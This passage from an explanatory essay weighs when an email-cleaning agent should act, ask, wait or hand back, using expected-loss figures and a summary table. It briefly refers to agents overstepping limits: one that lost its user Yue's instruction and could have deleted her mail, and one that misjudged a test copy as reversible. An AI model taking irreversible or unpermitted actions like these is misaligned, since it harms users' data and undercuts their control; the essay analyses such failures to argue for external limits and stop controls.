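| Move them to the trash folder | 0.05 × 3 | 0.15 |

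If the only choices are to delete permanently, ask or do nothing, an agent with a careful user should do nothing when it is less than 20% sure the user wants the deletion. It should ask between 20% and 99.8%, and delete without asking only above that. If it can use the trash folder instead, it can act without asking once it is more than 67% sure. Making a step reversible therefore prevents far more questions than making the agent slightly more confident.

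The third row uses the detection rate from Anthropic's test. With such an inattentive user, asking is almost as bad as deleting without permission, and much worse than leaving the emails alone. As in the off-switch game, the value of deferring depends on how good the person's judgement is. Asking about trivial steps can lower that value by using up the attention the person needs for important ones.

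#### When nobody answers

Suppose the user is away and takes an hour to reply on average. If the agent has other work to do and nothing depends on the emails, it can ask once and wait. If the delay would cause problems, it should compare waiting with the best choice it can make alone.

Without a trash folder, that choice is to leave the emails, with an expected loss of 4.75 minutes of the user's time. The user's answer can save at most this much, so an hour's wait is worthwhile only if each minute of delay is less of a burden than losing about five seconds of the user's time. Otherwise the agent should finish without deleting anything and report what it left undone. A time limit that led to permanent deletion would raise the expected loss to 30 minutes, so the agent should not treat silence as permission for an irreversible step like this one.

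The same reasoning gives a general rule for software agents:

| Response | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Act and report it | The user has allowed this kind of step and can undo it cheaply |
| Ask | The step is irreversible or the request is unclear, and the person can judge it |
| Wait and do other permitted work | The person hasn't answered, and the delay costs little |
| Hand back | The person says stop, the agent lacks the permission or ability to continue, or the system keeps blocking it |

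An agent can misjudge both what its user wants and whether a step is reversible, as the agent with the test copy did. Designers should therefore enforce the most important limits outside the agent and provide a stop control that works without its cooperation. In Yue's case, an email permission that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have protected her inbox even after the agent lost her instruction.
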